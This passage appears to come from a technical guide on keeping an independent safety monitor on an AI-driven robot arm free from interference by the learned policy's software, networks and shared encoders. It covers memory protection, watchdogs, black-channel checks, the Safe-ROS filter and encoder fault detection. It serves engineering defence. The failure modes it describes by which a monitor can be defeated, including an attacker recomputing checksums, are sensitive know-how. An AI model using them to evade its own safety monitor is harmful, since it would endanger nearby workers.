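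An isolated processor can still depend on the AI for its inputs. NVIDIA describes a forklift that loads trailers while monitored by warehouse cameras. Decision logic on the safety island temporarily mutes the forklift's onboard safety system when the forklift is inside a trailer and the AI finds no workers in the loading area. A separate program checks for blocked cameras and unfamiliar images and can have the onboard system reactivated. But if the AI overlooks a worker in an image that seems normal, the island can wrongly mute the onboard system even though its processors, power supply and clocks are working correctly.

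## Keeping uncertified software from disturbing the monitor on shared computers and networks

Software can defeat a monitor without damaging any hardware. If the policy and the monitor run on the same computer, the policy's software can overwrite the monitor's memory, take processor time the monitor needs, or corrupt or withhold the monitor's data. Bad or missing data can also affect a monitor on a separate computer, because the two computers usually share a network.

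Annex F of IEC 61508-3 is titled "Techniques for achieving non-interference between software elements on a single computer" (IEC, 2010). The annex is informative, so a builder may use other techniques but must still show that the policy can't interfere with the monitor. Ladkin points out that the standard also requires builders to show this for pre-existing software in the same system. On the example arm, that includes the operating system, the graphics driver and the library that runs the neural network.

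Not all software on a shared computer has to meet the monitor's standard. exida sorts software components into three grades. A single failure of a C3 component can disable the safety function. A C2 component only performs diagnostics, so it takes at least two failures to disable the safety function. A C1 component performs no diagnostics, and the builder has shown that none of its failures can make a safety function fail. If the arm's speed limit is SIL 2, the monitoring program must meet SIL 2, a program that tests the monitor's memory needs only SIL 1, and the policy needs neither. exida warns that the initial grades are rarely all correct. A graphics driver may be graded C1 at first even though it can write to all of the computer's memory, including the monitor's.

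### Overwriting the monitor's memory

Suppose the policy's software reserves memory for a camera image, and someone later fits a camera with a higher resolution. The program copies the larger image into the old space, and the surplus pixels overwrite the neighbouring memory, where the monitor keeps its speed limit as a 16-bit number. Two white pixels, each stored as 255, change the limit from 250 mm/s to 65,535 mm/s. The monitor still runs on time and compares the tool's speed with the limit in every cycle, but the arm cannot move fast enough to trigger a stop.

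Memory protection keeps the task controller's policy from overwriting the monitor's memory. Hardware in the processor checks every memory access against a list of areas that the running program may use. If the policy's program tries to copy data past the edge of its area, the hardware blocks the write and the operating system halts the program. A hypervisor, a small program that runs beneath the operating systems, can keep the policy and its ordinary operating system in one partition and the monitor in another.

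Memory protection has two common gaps. First, cameras, network cards and graphics processors can write to memory without going through the processor's cores, so the builder needs another protection unit to check those writes. Second, an operating system's kernel and drivers can change the protection settings, so a bug in the graphics driver can overwrite the monitor if the monitor runs as a program under the policy's operating system. A hypervisor can confine the driver to the policy's partition, but the hypervisor then becomes C3 software.

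The monitor can also check its own data by storing the limit twice, once as 250 and once with every bit inverted (65,285). Before each comparison, it checks that the two values add up to 65,535. If white pixels overwrite both copies, the sum is 131,070 and the monitor stops the arm. This check detects changed data, but it does not help if the stray write damages the checking program itself.

### Taking the monitor's processor time

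The monitor needs regular processor time as well as intact memory. Suppose it needs 1 ms in every 4 ms cycle, and the policy's software starts compressing its log files at a higher priority. If the compression takes 80 ms, a tool moving at 1.75 m/s travels 140 mm unchecked. The policy's software can also block the monitor by crashing while it holds a lock, a marker that reserves shared data for one program at a time.

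Fixed time slots solve the priority problem. In each 4 ms cycle, the scheduler might give 1 ms to the monitor, 2 ms to the motion controller and 1 ms to everything else. It interrupts any program still running when its slot ends, so the monitor's slot must cover its longest possible run. Interrupting a program doesn't release the locks it holds, so the monitor should never wait for a lock that the policy's software can hold.

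The monitor still needs an external window watchdog because the scheduler can also fail. If the watchdog accepts a restart only between 3 and 5 ms after the previous one and the monitor takes 6 ms, the watchdog cuts torque to the drives at 5 ms. The restart signal has to come from the end of the monitor's calculation, because a timer could keep restarting the watchdog long after the calculation has hung. The watchdog should also act directly on the torque circuit.

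### Delays through caches, memory and graphics processors

A monitor with its own core and protected memory can still run late, because the cores of a modern processor usually share a cache (a small, fast memory that holds recently used data) and the connection to the much slower main memory. On many robot computers, the graphics processor also uses the same main memory.

A large policy puts a heavy load on that connection. If it has 3 billion weights of 2 bytes each, the graphics processor must read 6 GB to calculate one set of joint targets. At 200 GB per second, that takes 30 ms. A policy that produces new targets every 50 ms therefore saturates the connection 60% of the time.

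The table shows how this could affect a monitor that makes 20,000 memory accesses in each 4 ms cycle. The access times are illustrative.

| Situation | Time per access | Time for 20,000 accesses |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor's data is in the cache | 10 ns | 0.2 ms |
| The policy's data has displaced it | 100 ns | 2 ms |
| The policy also saturates the connection to main memory | 300 ns | 6 ms |

In the last case, the monitor misses its deadline even though the policy has not accessed the monitor's memory or used its core. A test with the policy idle would not reveal the problem, and a larger policy could introduce it without any change to the monitor.

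A monitor that uses the graphics processor, perhaps to calculate distances to obstacles, may have to wait for the policy's current block of work to finish. The simplest remedy is to keep the monitor off the graphics processor. Some processors can also reduce delays from shared cache and memory by reserving part of the cache for one core or limiting the other cores' memory traffic. A speed check needs only the joint angles, the arm's dimensions and a short program, so the builder can often put them all in a small private memory beside the monitor's core.

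The builder should measure the monitor's running time while the policy works at full load and another program continuously reads and writes memory. This test can miss the combination of loads that slows the monitor most, so the watchdog is still necessary. With a working watchdog, a memory delay stops production instead of endangering people. If the stops become too frequent, the monitor needs its own processor.

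exida says independence is usually easier to show in hardware than in software, because engineers can separate hardware physically. Analog Devices' *Freedom from Interference* comes to a similar conclusion about car chips that carry a safety-related front camera signal and an ordinary rear one. Separate clocks, power supplies and memories for each channel are the most effective protection and the most expensive, and are typically feasible only in a new design. Diagnostics inside the chip can instead shut down a faulty ordinary channel, provided the manufacturer developed the whole chip to the required safety grade. The remaining option is to check the data over its entire path, from the camera to the computer that uses it.

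### Corrupting or withholding the monitor's data

Wrong data can defeat a monitor even if it runs on time in protected memory. Suppose the motion controller copies the arm's six joint angles into a shared buffer every millisecond and the monitor reads them there. If the copying routine hangs while the drives continue at their last commanded speed, the angles in the buffer stop changing. The monitor calculates speed from the difference between successive readings, so it gets zero while the arm is still moving.

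The device that measures the joint angles adds a counter to each reading, and the monitor stops the arm if the counter stops advancing. The monitor also checks that each angle is within the joint's range and that the joint could have reached it since the last reading.

The interface between the monitor and the policy should be one-way. The policy may read whether the monitor has stopped the arm, but it has no command for changing a limit, clearing a stop or suspending a check. In a 2011 report, the Finnish research centre VTT recommends separating safety-critical code from standard code and keeping the connections between modules narrow and controlled, partly to limit the spread of errors. The 61508 Association (2023) notes that the simple data links in interfaced process plants typically use a non-routable protocol, so messages from other networks cannot reach the safety controller through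 them.

A one-way interface doesn't protect against a flood of messages, because even rejecting a message takes processor time. The monitor's network hardware should discard excess traffic before it reaches the processor.

### Combining ordinary signals with safety signals

The monitor's output needs the same protection as its input. The 2015 edition of ISO 13849-1 forbids any logical combination of ordinary and safety data that could weaken a safety signal, and gives an OR gate as an example. A safety case should take the exact wording from the current fourth edition, which ISO published in April 2023. The third row of this table shows the design error that the rule prevents, which Hauke and colleagues also describe.

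| Monitor | Task controller | Motors with an OR gate | Motors with an AND gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permits motion | Permits motion | On | On |
| Permits motion | Does not | On | Off |
| Does not | Permits motion | On | Off |
| Does not | Does not | Off | Off |

With the AND gate, the task controller can only add stops of its own.

Whether an OR gate or an AND gate is safe depends on what the signals mean. If a 1 means "stop" instead of "permit motion", an OR gate is safe because either side can stop the arm, and an AND gate is dangerous because the arm stops only when both sides send a 1. A reviewer therefore has to check what each combination of signals does and can't just search the program for OR gates.

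The same reasoning applies to numbers. A policy that handles a fragile part may ask the monitor for a lower speed limit, and the monitor can safely accept the request if it always uses the smaller value:

limit = min(250 mm/s, requested limit)

A faulty request for 2,500 mm/s then has no effect, and a faulty request for zero stops the arm. Timers can break the rule in a way that is harder to notice. If the monitor waits before removing torque and the task controller sets the length of the wait, a value of one hour effectively cancels the stop.

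### Safety messages on an ordinary network

Running separate safety wiring through a robot is expensive, so manufacturers often send safety messages over the same network as ordinary data. They treat the network as a black channel, meaning they assume it can do anything to a message and rely on the sending and receiving devices to detect any errors. The cables, the switches and the policy's network software can then remain uncertified.

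Control Design's *How to expand the fieldbus and enable functional safety of a robot* (2025) describes how NexCobot, a maker of robot controllers, uses one controller for operation and another for safety. The safety data travels by Fail Safe over EtherCAT, a black-channel protocol standardised in IEC 61784-3 for functions up to SIL 3.

Four checks do most of the work in a black channel.

| Check | How it works | What it detects | Example on the arm |
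|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence number | The sender increases a number with each message | Lost, repeated or reordered messages | A faulty switch keeps sending the same joint angles |
| Source identifier | Each message names its sender | Messages from the wrong device | After a wiring mistake, the monitor receives a neighbouring robot's angles |
| Checksum | The sender calculates a number from the contents, and the receiver repeats the calculation | Corrupted contents | Interference from a motor changes one digit of an angle |
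| Timeout | The receiver stops the arm if no valid message arrives in time | Silence and long gaps | Someone cuts the cable, or camera traffic blocks the network |

The monitor needs all four checks because a repeated message still has a valid checksum, and a message from the wrong robot may happen to have the expected sequence number.

The checksum also has to be long enough. If the encoder sends a message every 4 ms, the monitor receives 900,000 an hour. Suppose the network corrupts one in a million, or 0.9 per hour. A 16-bit checksum accepts about one randomly garbled message in 65,536, and a 32-bit checksum about one in 4.3 billion:

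16 bits: 0.9 / 65,536 ≈ 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ undetected errors per hour

32 bits: 0.9 / (4.3 × 10⁹) ≈ 2.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ undetected errors per hour

PL d allows fewer than 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour for the whole safety function, and errors that the shorter checksum misses could alone reach 14 times that limit. The estimate is pessimistic because a wrong angle usually lasts only until the next message.

These checks protect a message only between the device that adds the checksum and the device that verifies it. If the task controller reads the raw angles and adds the checksum itself, any errors it introduces into the angles will pass the checks. The checks are designed to catch accidental faults, and an attacker who knows the message format can get past them by calculating a correct checksum.

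Even if the protocol is certified, the builder must still compare the robot's network and timeout settings with the communications subclause of ISO 10218-1:2025.

### Choosing the timeout

Until the timeout expires, the monitor doesn't know that it has lost the link. With a timeout of 50 ms and a tool speed of 1 m/s, the tool travels:

1 m/s × 0.05 s = 50 mm

Like the 35 mm in the earlier network example, this distance belongs in the margin around the forbidden zone.

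A shorter timeout reduces the distance but causes more unnecessary stops. The table assumes a message every 4 ms and a network that loses 1% of messages at random.

| Timeout | Consecutive losses that stop the arm | Travel at 1 m/s | Unnecessary stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 ms | 3 | 12 mm | About one an hour |
| 16 ms | 4 | 16 mm | One every 5 days |
| 20 ms | 5 | 20 mm | One every 15 months |
| 50 ms | 12 | 50 mm | Practically none |

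On these figures, 20 ms looks like a good choice. But real networks tend to lose messages in bursts, so the builder should measure the losses with the policy's cameras running before choosing.

A timeout that only measures the gap between messages can miss a growing delay. Suppose the encoder sends a message every 4 ms, but an overloaded switch forwards one only every 5 ms and stores the rest. The messages arrive in order, with valid checksums and no long gaps. After one second, the switch has forwarded 200 of 250 messages, and the newest angle the monitor receives is 200 ms old. If the tool is moving at 1 m/s, it is 200 mm from the position the monitor calculates. To detect this delay, the monitor can send a new number with each request and require the encoder to return that number in its reply within the time limit.

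### Safety filters on the policy's computer

Robotics researchers often pair a learned policy with a safety filter, a program that changes or blocks the policy's commands before they reach the motion controller. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) argues that safety training inside a model cannot replace "non-bypassable enforcement at execution time". It defines an external guardrail as one designed to be operationally independent of the models it monitors.

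Research filters often do not meet that definition because they run on the same computer as the policy and use the same state estimate, the calculated positions of the robot and the objects around it. If the estimate places a fixture 100 mm too far away, the policy may drive the arm into it, and the filter allows the movement because it uses the same wrong position.

Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025), in *Safe-ROS*, describe a more ambitious design, in which a small, formally verified program supervises a robot's ordinary navigation software. They built it with the Robot Operating System (ROS), widely used software that passes messages between a robot's programs. Their robot was a four-wheeled AgileX Scout Mini for inspecting nuclear sites. It works as follows:

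1. A laser scanner measures the distances to nearby objects, and both the navigation software and the safety program read them.
2. If the smallest distance is below 5 cm, the safety program sends a stop message.
3. An intermediate program normally forwards the navigation software's speed commands to the motors. When it receives a stop message, it replaces them with zero.

The researchers checked the safety program's decision logic with a model checker, a tool that explores every possible behaviour of a program. They confirmed that whenever the program records that an obstacle is too close, it eventually records that the robot has stopped. They also proved that a model of the intermediate program always outputs zero speed while a stop request is active.

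They then tested the robot on a route with three inspection points. In simulation, the safety program stopped the robot often, even after the researchers adjusted the navigation settings to avoid unsafe paths. In the laboratory, they moved cones and barrels away from their mapped positions, sometimes while the robot was driving, and it stopped every time an obstacle came within the limit. They don't report how many trials they ran, so the result can't be used to estimate a failure rate.

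The proof sets no deadline for stopping, because the model checker doesn't support explicit timing. A robot that stopped after a minute would satisfy the proven property, yet at 1 m/s it would cover the entire 5 cm in 50 ms. The safety program also records a stop as soon as it sends the stop message, without measuring the robot's speed. Benjumea and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees mainly concern the program's internal decisions and don't account for perception errors, message delays or uncertainty in the motors.

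They write that a final version should have independent, diverse and segregated systems, ideally with different computers and redundant sensors. They acknowledge that both systems in the prototype ran on the same hardware and shared the laser scanner, computing resources and some ROS packages. The safety program used a different programming language and ran outside ROS, which protects against some shared software errors but not against an overloaded processor or a faulty scanner.

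Separate computers alone would not fix a weakness in the stopping path. The intermediate program forwards commands unless it receives a stop message, so if the safety program crashes while the robot is driving normally, the robot keeps driving unsupervised. The example arm, by contrast, moves only while its monitor continuously permits it. Safe-ROS could work the same way if the intermediate program required a new permission every 50 ms. Benjumea and colleagues note that a hardware cut-off could perform the present stop function, but they chose software because they want the safety system to do more complex things later, such as guiding the robot back to a door.

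### How rarely research papers describe independent safety mechanisms

In *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control*, Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen (2026) checked papers on 324 general-purpose robot manipulation models against 149 criteria for industrial use. The table shows the results for the criteria most closely related to monitor independence.

| Criterion | Models that met it |
|---|---|
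| Several independent mechanisms for assessing and enforcing safety | 5 (1.5%) |
| Safety checks that operate independently of the robot's actions | 1 (0.3%) |
| Real-time operation across all relevant parts of the system | 1 (0.3%) |
| Core timing and safety maintained when computing power runs short | 0 |
| Safety rules that stay in force after retraining | 0 |
| Behaviour checked against industrial safety standards | 0 |

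A language model, GPT-5.1, made all 48,276 judgements and was instructed to reject any criterion that a paper didn't clearly support. Kube and colleagues compared its answers on three papers with an expert's. The model missed 22.6% of the criteria the expert accepted and accepted 1.9% of those the expert rejected. They therefore regard the overall scores as a cautious lower estimate.

That reasoning is weaker for a criterion that almost no model meets. If the 1.9% error rate applied to the criterion on independent mechanisms, it would produce about six false positives among 324 models, more than the five the survey found to meet it. The true number could be zero or somewhat above five, but it is very unlikely to be large.

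The criterion is also broader than independence in functional safety. A second learned model that checks the first could satisfy it, even if both ran on one graphics processor. On the other hand, because the survey judged papers rather than installed robots, it may have missed safeguards that the papers didn't mention, such as a certified speed limit built into a research arm. The results therefore show that researchers give little attention to independent safety mechanisms, but they don't show how many robots lack them.

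A filter that runs on the policy's computer can still be useful. If its developers have proved that its logic is correct for accurate data that arrives on time, they can claim that, along with any reduction in violations they measured in their tests. To claim a performance level, they would have to assess everything the filter depends on, including the operating system and the sensors. They also cannot call the filter independent if it uses the policy's state estimate.

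On the example arm, a filter that made speed violations rarer would hardly reduce accidents after a monitor failure, for the same reason that a better policy hardly reduces them. The filter could help more with hazards the monitor doesn't cover, such as dropping a heavy part, but those hazards would still count as having no independent barrier.

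## Measuring joint motion when both sides use the same encoder

A monitor with its own computer, protected memory and a checked network still fails if it receives the wrong joint angles. On many arms, the monitor gets joint angles from the same encoders that the motion controller uses. One faulty encoder can then make the arm move too fast and prevent the monitor from detecting the extra speed.

### How a joint measures its angle

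A rotary encoder converts the position of a shaft into an electrical signal. In most designs, the shaft turns a finely patterned disc or ring past a sensor, which detects light in optical encoders and a magnetic field in magnetic ones. An incremental encoder outputs only changes in angle, so the receiver has to count them from a known starting point. An absolute encoder outputs the angle itself as soon as it has power.

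A resolver uses coils instead of a pattern. An alternating voltage in one coil induces voltages in two others set at right angles, and the strengths of these voltages vary with the sine and cosine of the shaft angle. The standard for safety-rated encoders, IEC's *Adjustable speed electrical power drive systems* (2021), also covers resolvers. According to the standard, resolvers usually contain no electronics, so the unit that receives their signals must process them.

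Suppose each joint of the example arm has a 100:1 gearbox. An encoder on the motor shaft turns 100 times for each turn of the joint, so a 1-degree error at the encoder shifts the calculated joint angle by only 0.01 degrees. The drive also needs the motor's angle to send current to the right windings. An encoder on the output side of the gearbox measures the joint itself, including any play or twist in the gears, but a 1-degree error there moves the calculated tool position by 17 mm at full reach.

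The motion controller needs the motor-side encoder anyway, while a second encoder costs money, takes up space in the joint and needs more wires through the arm. Builders therefore often send one encoder's signal to both the motion controller and the monitor.

### The slipping coupling

Suppose a friction clamp connects the encoder to the base joint's motor. As the encoder's bearing wears, it becomes harder to turn and the clamp starts to slip, so the encoder turns once for every two turns of the motor. The policy commands a tool speed of 250 mm/s at full reach, which requires 239 motor revolutions per minute.

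1. The motor turns at 239 revolutions per minute, but the encoder reports half of that.
2. The motion controller detects that the joint is falling behind its target and adds torque.
3. The measured speed reaches 239 revolutions per minute when the motor is really turning at 477.
4. The monitor calculates a tool speed of 250 mm/s and permits the movement, although the tool is moving at 500 mm/s.

The tool now has four times the expected kinetic energy and needs four times the distance to stop at the same deceleration. The calculated position also falls another 250 mm behind the real one every second, so the tool can enter the forbidden zone while the calculated position is still well outside it.

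A second safety processor that reads the same encoder also calculates 250 mm/s, so the cross-check finds no difference. The monitor's two channels are separate only from the processors onwards.

A real coupling rarely slips at a constant ratio and is more likely to slip in jerks or come loose completely. Slipping can also disturb the motor, because the drive sends current to the wrong windings. In a motor with five pairs of magnetic poles, an 18-degree error is enough to eliminate the torque. But DGUV's *Do safe drive controls also require safe position encoders?* (2013) warns that builders can no longer rely on such disturbances to reveal a faulty encoder. Modern drives may sometimes control the motor without using a connected encoder. If a drive estimates the motor's angle from voltages and currents but still takes the joint's position from the encoder, the arm could keep moving smoothly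 at twice the intended speed.

### Checking the sine and cosine signals

Many encoders produce two voltages, one following the sine and the other the cosine of the position within each period of the pattern. The receiver can check them with a simple identity:

sin²φ + cos²φ = 1

The check calculates the square root of the sum of the squared sine and cosine voltages, called the phasor length, which should stay constant as the shaft turns. If the sine signal disappears, the length falls to zero twice in each period. DGUV estimates that the check detects at least 99% of dangerous faults in the signals, and quickly enough to stop the machine in time.

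The limits can be fairly wide. SEW-Eurodrive's *Safety encoder* requires a safe state when the length leaves the range from 350 to 700 mV. If one signal weakened to 350 mV and the other grew to 700 mV, the check would still pass, and the calculated angle could be wrong by up to 19.5 degrees of one signal period. With 128 periods per motor turn and a 100:1 gearbox, this error would shift the calculated tool position by only 0.03 mm.

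The check can't detect the slipping coupling, because the encoder's disc really is turning at half speed and its signals are correct for that speed. It can also miss several electrical faults:

- A fault can freeze both signals at valid values. Siemens' *Safety Integrated Function Manual* (2017) limits this risk to a few encoder types, such as those in which a microprocessor generates the signals.
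- Swapping the sine and cosine signals reverses the measured direction but leaves the phasor length unchanged.
- A circuit that automatically adjusts the signals' strength can restore the length after one signal has become faulty.
- The receiver can sample at the wrong moments. Suppose the sine signal falls from 500 to 250 mV and the receiver takes four samples per period, each halfway between the two signals' peaks. Each sample gives 395 mV and passes, although the length falls to 250 mV between samples.

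In the last case, IEC warns that a receiver that counts pulses may register a standstill while the machine is moving, because the weak signal no longer triggers the counter. IEC recommends at least six samples per period. SEW-Eurodrive requires at least eight with synchronous sampling and five with asynchronous sampling.

At a tool speed of 1.75 m/s, the base motor produces about 3,600 signal periods a second, so taking eight samples per period requires 28,500 samples a second. A monitor that receives a finished angle every 4 ms can't do this check itself. If the drive's ordinary software does it instead, the monitor relies on the task controller to report a faulty encoder. The check should therefore run in a certified part of the drive or in the monitor's own input circuit.

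### Two sensing elements in one housing

Some encoders produce both an incremental and an absolute signal. The receiver starts a counter at a reference point on the machine, adds the incremental changes and compares the total with the absolute angle. IEC requires the reference point to be independent of the absolute signal, because a counter that started from a wrong absolute angle would keep matching it. The encoder's design must also ensure that no undetectable fault can shift both values by the same amount.

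This comparison can reveal a lost count, a dead sensor or a frozen value in one of the two signals. It misses the slipping coupling because both sensing elements depend on the same shaft. They may also share a bearing, a power supply and a disc that can come loose from the shaft.

For speed alone, IEC allows a monitor to treat the sine and cosine signals as two channels if the encoder generates them independently and the monitor processes them independently. Neither signal shows the direction of movement by itself. Speed without direction may be enough for a spindle, but an arm's tool speed depends on which way each joint turns. If two joints each move the tool at 200 mm/s along the same line, the tool moves at 400 mm/s when they act in the same direction and stays still when they act in opposite directions. The forbidden zone also requires positions, so the example monitor can't treat the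 two signals as separate channels.

### A second encoder after the gearbox

With encoders on both sides of the gearbox, the monitor can divide the motor angle by 100 and compare the result with the joint angle. When the motor-side coupling slips, the two values no longer match. The comparison can also reveal a slipping output-side encoder or broken gear teeth.

The angles never match exactly, even when everything works. Suppose the gearbox has a stiffness of 50,000 N·m per radian and the joint accelerates with 150 N·m. The gearbox then twists by:

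150 / 50,000 = 0.003 radians ≈ 0.17 degrees

Backlash, the play between gear teeth, might add 0.02 degrees, and encoder inaccuracies 0.03 degrees. Reading the encoders 0.2 ms apart while the joint turns at 100 degrees per second would add another 0.02 degrees. The total is 0.24 degrees, so the builder might set the tolerance at 0.3 degrees to avoid false alarms. At full reach, 0.3 degrees corresponds to 5.2 mm at the tool.

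The comparison can fail to detect a larger encoder error while the gearbox twists in the opposite direction. In the worst case, the undetected error is 0.54 degrees, or 9.4 mm at the tool, and the builder has to include that distance in the margin around the forbidden zone. A lighter gearbox with a stiffness of 15,000 N·m per radian would twist by 0.57 degrees under the same torque, so the tolerance would have to be about 0.7 degrees, or 12 mm at the tool.

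Comparing speeds instead of angles would work less well. If the gearbox twists by 0.17 degrees in the first 20 ms of a movement, the two encoders briefly differ by the equivalent of 150 mm/s at the tool. A speed comparison would have to tolerate this difference or average it over a longer time. An angle comparison can distinguish a slipping coupling from gearbox twist because the error from slipping keeps growing, while the twist has a limit.

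The table shows how quickly the angle comparison detects slipping when the monitor calculates 250 mm/s from the motor-side encoder. It leaves out the effects of twist and backlash.

| Share of the true speed that the encoder reports | True tool speed | Time until the angles differ by 0.3 degrees | Tool travel in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 mm/s | 21 ms | 10 mm |
| 90% | 278 mm/s | 0.19 s | 52 mm |
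| 99% | 253 mm/s | 2.1 s | 524 mm |

Slight slipping takes longer to detect, but in the meantime the tool is barely above the limit.

### Comparing the encoder with the motor

A monitor without a second encoder can check whether the measured motion fits the motor's electrical behaviour. Current alone is a weak guide to motion. At constant speed, the motor mainly overcomes friction, so doubling the speed may change the current only slightly. Doubling the acceleration requires much more current, but so does picking up a heavier workpiece.

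Voltage is a better indicator because a turning motor generates a voltage in proportion to its speed. Suppose the base motor generates 0.5 volts for each radian per second. In the slipping example, it generates 25 volts, but the encoder's reading implies 12.5. To calculate the generated voltage, the monitor has to subtract the voltage lost in the windings, which depends on their temperature. If the windings have a resistance of 1 ohm and carry 5 amperes, warming them by 60 °C raises this loss by about 1.2 volts. Ignoring that change would put the tool speed estimate off by about 24 mm/s, which is small enough that the monitor could still detect the slipping coupling.

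At standstill the motor generates no voltage, so this method can't detect an arm that is slowly sinking. DGUV also considers such comparisons difficult in practice because they require detailed knowledge of the drive, the control circuit and the motor. One of them predicts the movement from the drive signal, and DGUV restricts it to machines without external forces such as gravity on a vertical axis. Gravity acts on the example arm's shoulder and elbow in almost every pose. The monitor must also measure the voltage and current itself, or it depends on the ordinary drive software again.

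### Why the following error can look normal

A joint's following error is the difference between the angle the motion controller requests and the angle it measures. Many controllers stop a joint when this error becomes too large.

This check detects an encoder that comes completely loose during a movement. If the controller requests 14.3 degrees per second and the measured angle doesn't change, the error reaches a 2-degree limit after 140 ms. Meanwhile, the controller keeps adding torque. If the tool accelerates at 10 m/s² from the start, it reaches 1.4 m/s and travels about 100 mm before the check stops it.

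With the slipping coupling, the following error stays small because the controller doubles the motor's speed to bring the measured angle back to its target.

The check also fails if an encoder freezes while the drive is holding the arm still, because the requested and measured angles stay the same even if the arm starts to sink. Siemens warns that a suspended axis could move downwards without the drive detecting it. To prevent this, it recommends either a second encoder or one with analogue signal generation, plus measures against a loose coupling.

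### Making the coupling strong enough to exclude the fault

If no check can detect a loose coupling, the builder has to show that the coupling won't come loose, an argument called a fault exclusion. DGUV considers a fault exclusion essential for a Category 3 monitor with a single conventional encoder, unless the drive has additional checks. Choosing Category 2, which relies on periodic tests instead of tolerating single faults, doesn't avoid the problem because no test can check the coupling during operation.

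The argument rests on making the connection much stronger than it needs to be. IEC lists the following safety factors in an informative annex.

| Connection | Factor with calculation and a test | Factor with calculation only |
|---|---|---|
| Interlocking parts, such as a key in a slot | 2 for steel, against fatigue fracture | 5, against fatigue fracture |
| Friction, such as a bolted clamp | 4, against slipping | 10, against slipping |

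Suppose accelerating the encoder's rotor takes up to 0.02 N·m and turning its bearing in the cold takes 0.03 N·m. A friction clamp then has to transmit 0.05 N·m. The builder must show that the clamp can hold 0.2 N·m if it is tested, or 0.5 N·m if it is not.

Connections other than the clamp on the motor shaft can also fail. The encoder's housing might turn with the shaft, or its disc might come loose. IEC also requires measures against a seized bearing, which can overload even a good coupling. A designer can exclude sudden seizure by choosing and mounting the bearing correctly, but wear is unavoidable. The builder must either ensure that a worn bearing can't cause danger, detect the wear early, or have the encoder replaced before the bearing reaches the end of its life. Brakes can also damage the mounting, because engaging them sends shocks through the motor shaft. IEC describes an additional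 shock test for motors with brakes.

The exclusion applies only if the builder mounts the encoder as specified. Computer & Automation's *news from the field of functional safety* lists what the specification covers for one angle encoder, including the shaft's materials and surfaces and the screws' lengths, locking and tightening torques. Computer & Automation's *innovations in drive technology* describes motors from Heidrive, which says their encoder mounting can withstand a 20-fold overload. Heidrive records each motor's assembly data under its serial number. A technician who replaces an encoder and tightens the screws by feel invalidates the exclusion, even if the robot works normally afterwards.

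### What the standards require of encoders

IEC 61800-5-2 covers drives with built-in safety functions. Its current edition, IEC's *Adjustable speed electrical power drive systems* (2016), updates the list of faults that designers must consider in motion and position sensors. According to IEC, this list is meant for ordinary encoders connected to safety-rated drives. The companion standard, IEC 61800-5-3, covers encoders that are themselves safety-rated, up to SIL 3. The maker of a safety-rated encoder must analyse the faults of the specific product instead of using the drive standard's list.

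A single encoder often has parts without a duplicate, such as the chip that generates both signals, but Category 3 requires that no single fault cause loss of the safety function. The IEC resolves this with "ideal fault detection", meaning that the system detects every dangerous failure and reaches a safe state before anyone can be harmed. The design must exclude any possible fault that the checks can't detect, such as a broken encoder shaft. If the signals depend on one chip without separate internal channels, the encoder can't be rated above Category 3 on this basis.

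The drive or the monitor may perform some of the checks instead of the encoder, but the encoder's maker must then specify those checks in the instructions. Encoders with simple square-wave outputs have to detect their own faults, because those signals don't contain enough information for the receiver to do it. The maker of a magnetic encoder must also state the strongest external magnetic field the encoder can tolerate.

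### When one certified encoder is enough

DGUV concludes that ordinary encoders can work in safety functions, but the builder needs failure rates, component lists and a fault analysis, which usually requires the manufacturer's help. With a certified encoder, the builder mainly has to choose one with a suitable performance level, add its PFH to that of the drive and confirm that the drive performs the checks listed on the encoder's data sheet. A fault exclusion or a separate check must also cover the coupling.

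Even good encoders can use a noticeable part of the allowed failure rate. SEW-Eurodrive gives one encoder a PFH of 1.88 × 10⁻⁸ per hour at up to 60 °C, rising to 5.0 × 10⁻⁸ once it is mounted on a motor that heats it. The example arm's tool speed depends on all six joints, so the six encoders together contribute:

6 × 5.0 × 10⁻⁸ = 3.0 × 10⁻⁷ per hour

That is 30% of the limit for PL d, before the builder adds the processors and the stopping circuit.

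A motor-side encoder's certification doesn't cover the arm's gearboxes. For gears inside an encoder, IEC suggests a mean time to dangerous failure of 150 years if no better data exist. Applying that figure to the arm's six gearboxes would give 4.6 × 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, well above the limit for PL d. The builder therefore needs much better evidence about the gearboxes or a measurement on the output side. Even then, a brake on the motor shaft can't hold a joint whose gears have broken.

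### When two encoders fail together

Two ordinary encoders may achieve a PFH similar to that of one certified encoder. Given the values used earlier for a two-channel monitor with a beta factor of 2%, a pair would have a PFH of 4.5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. This figure assumes that the encoders share few causes of failure, which depends on how the builder installs them.

| What the encoders share | How both can fail | How to reduce the risk |
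|---|---|---|
| Shaft or coupling | The coupling slips and both report half the speed | Attach them separately, preferably on opposite sides of the gearbox |
| Cable | Repeated bending damages the wires to both | Use separate cables and check each signal |
| Magnetic disturbance | A nearby brake coil shifts the readings of two magnetic encoders | Combine a magnetic encoder with an optical one |
| Power supply | A low voltage distorts both signals | Monitor the voltage or use separate supplies |
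| Input circuit | A frozen buffer supplies old angles from both | Give each monitoring channel its own input |

Siemens doesn't allow both encoders on the same shaft if the second one is there to guard against a loose coupling. DGUV allows a shared mounting if the builder can exclude a coupling fault for at least one of the encoders. The two positions are compatible because the monitor can detect when one encoder slips if the other is strongly coupled.

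Placing the encoders on opposite sides of the gearbox also helps detect some disturbances that affect both. With a 100:1 gearbox, if a magnetic field shifts both readings by 1 degree, the motor-side encoder indicates a joint error of 0.01 degrees and the output-side encoder indicates an error of 1 degree, so comparing them reveals the difference. If both encoders were on the motor shaft, their readings would still agree.

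### What commercial suppliers document

Suppliers may certify the coupling and the encoder's electronics separately. A product table from the encoder manufacturer Heidenhain (2018) lists a fault exclusion for the mechanical coupling of its ERM 2200 but no version of that encoder for safety-related applications. A builder who reads only the fault exclusion might wrongly assume that the whole encoder is safety-rated.

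Robot makers' documents often describe the safety function as a whole. FANUC's safety function relies on servo motor data, so the monitor and the motion loop both depend on motor-side measurements.

Six single encoders, each with SEW-Eurodrive's figure of 5.0 × 10⁻⁸, would already add up to more than the PFH of 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour that Universal Robots gives as the upper limit for each safety function. The rating limits how often the encoders may fail, but it doesn't show whether each joint has one encoder or two, or where they are. Collaborative arms often have encoders on both sides of the gearbox, but a buyer should ask which of them the monitor reads and how large a difference between their readings it tolerates.

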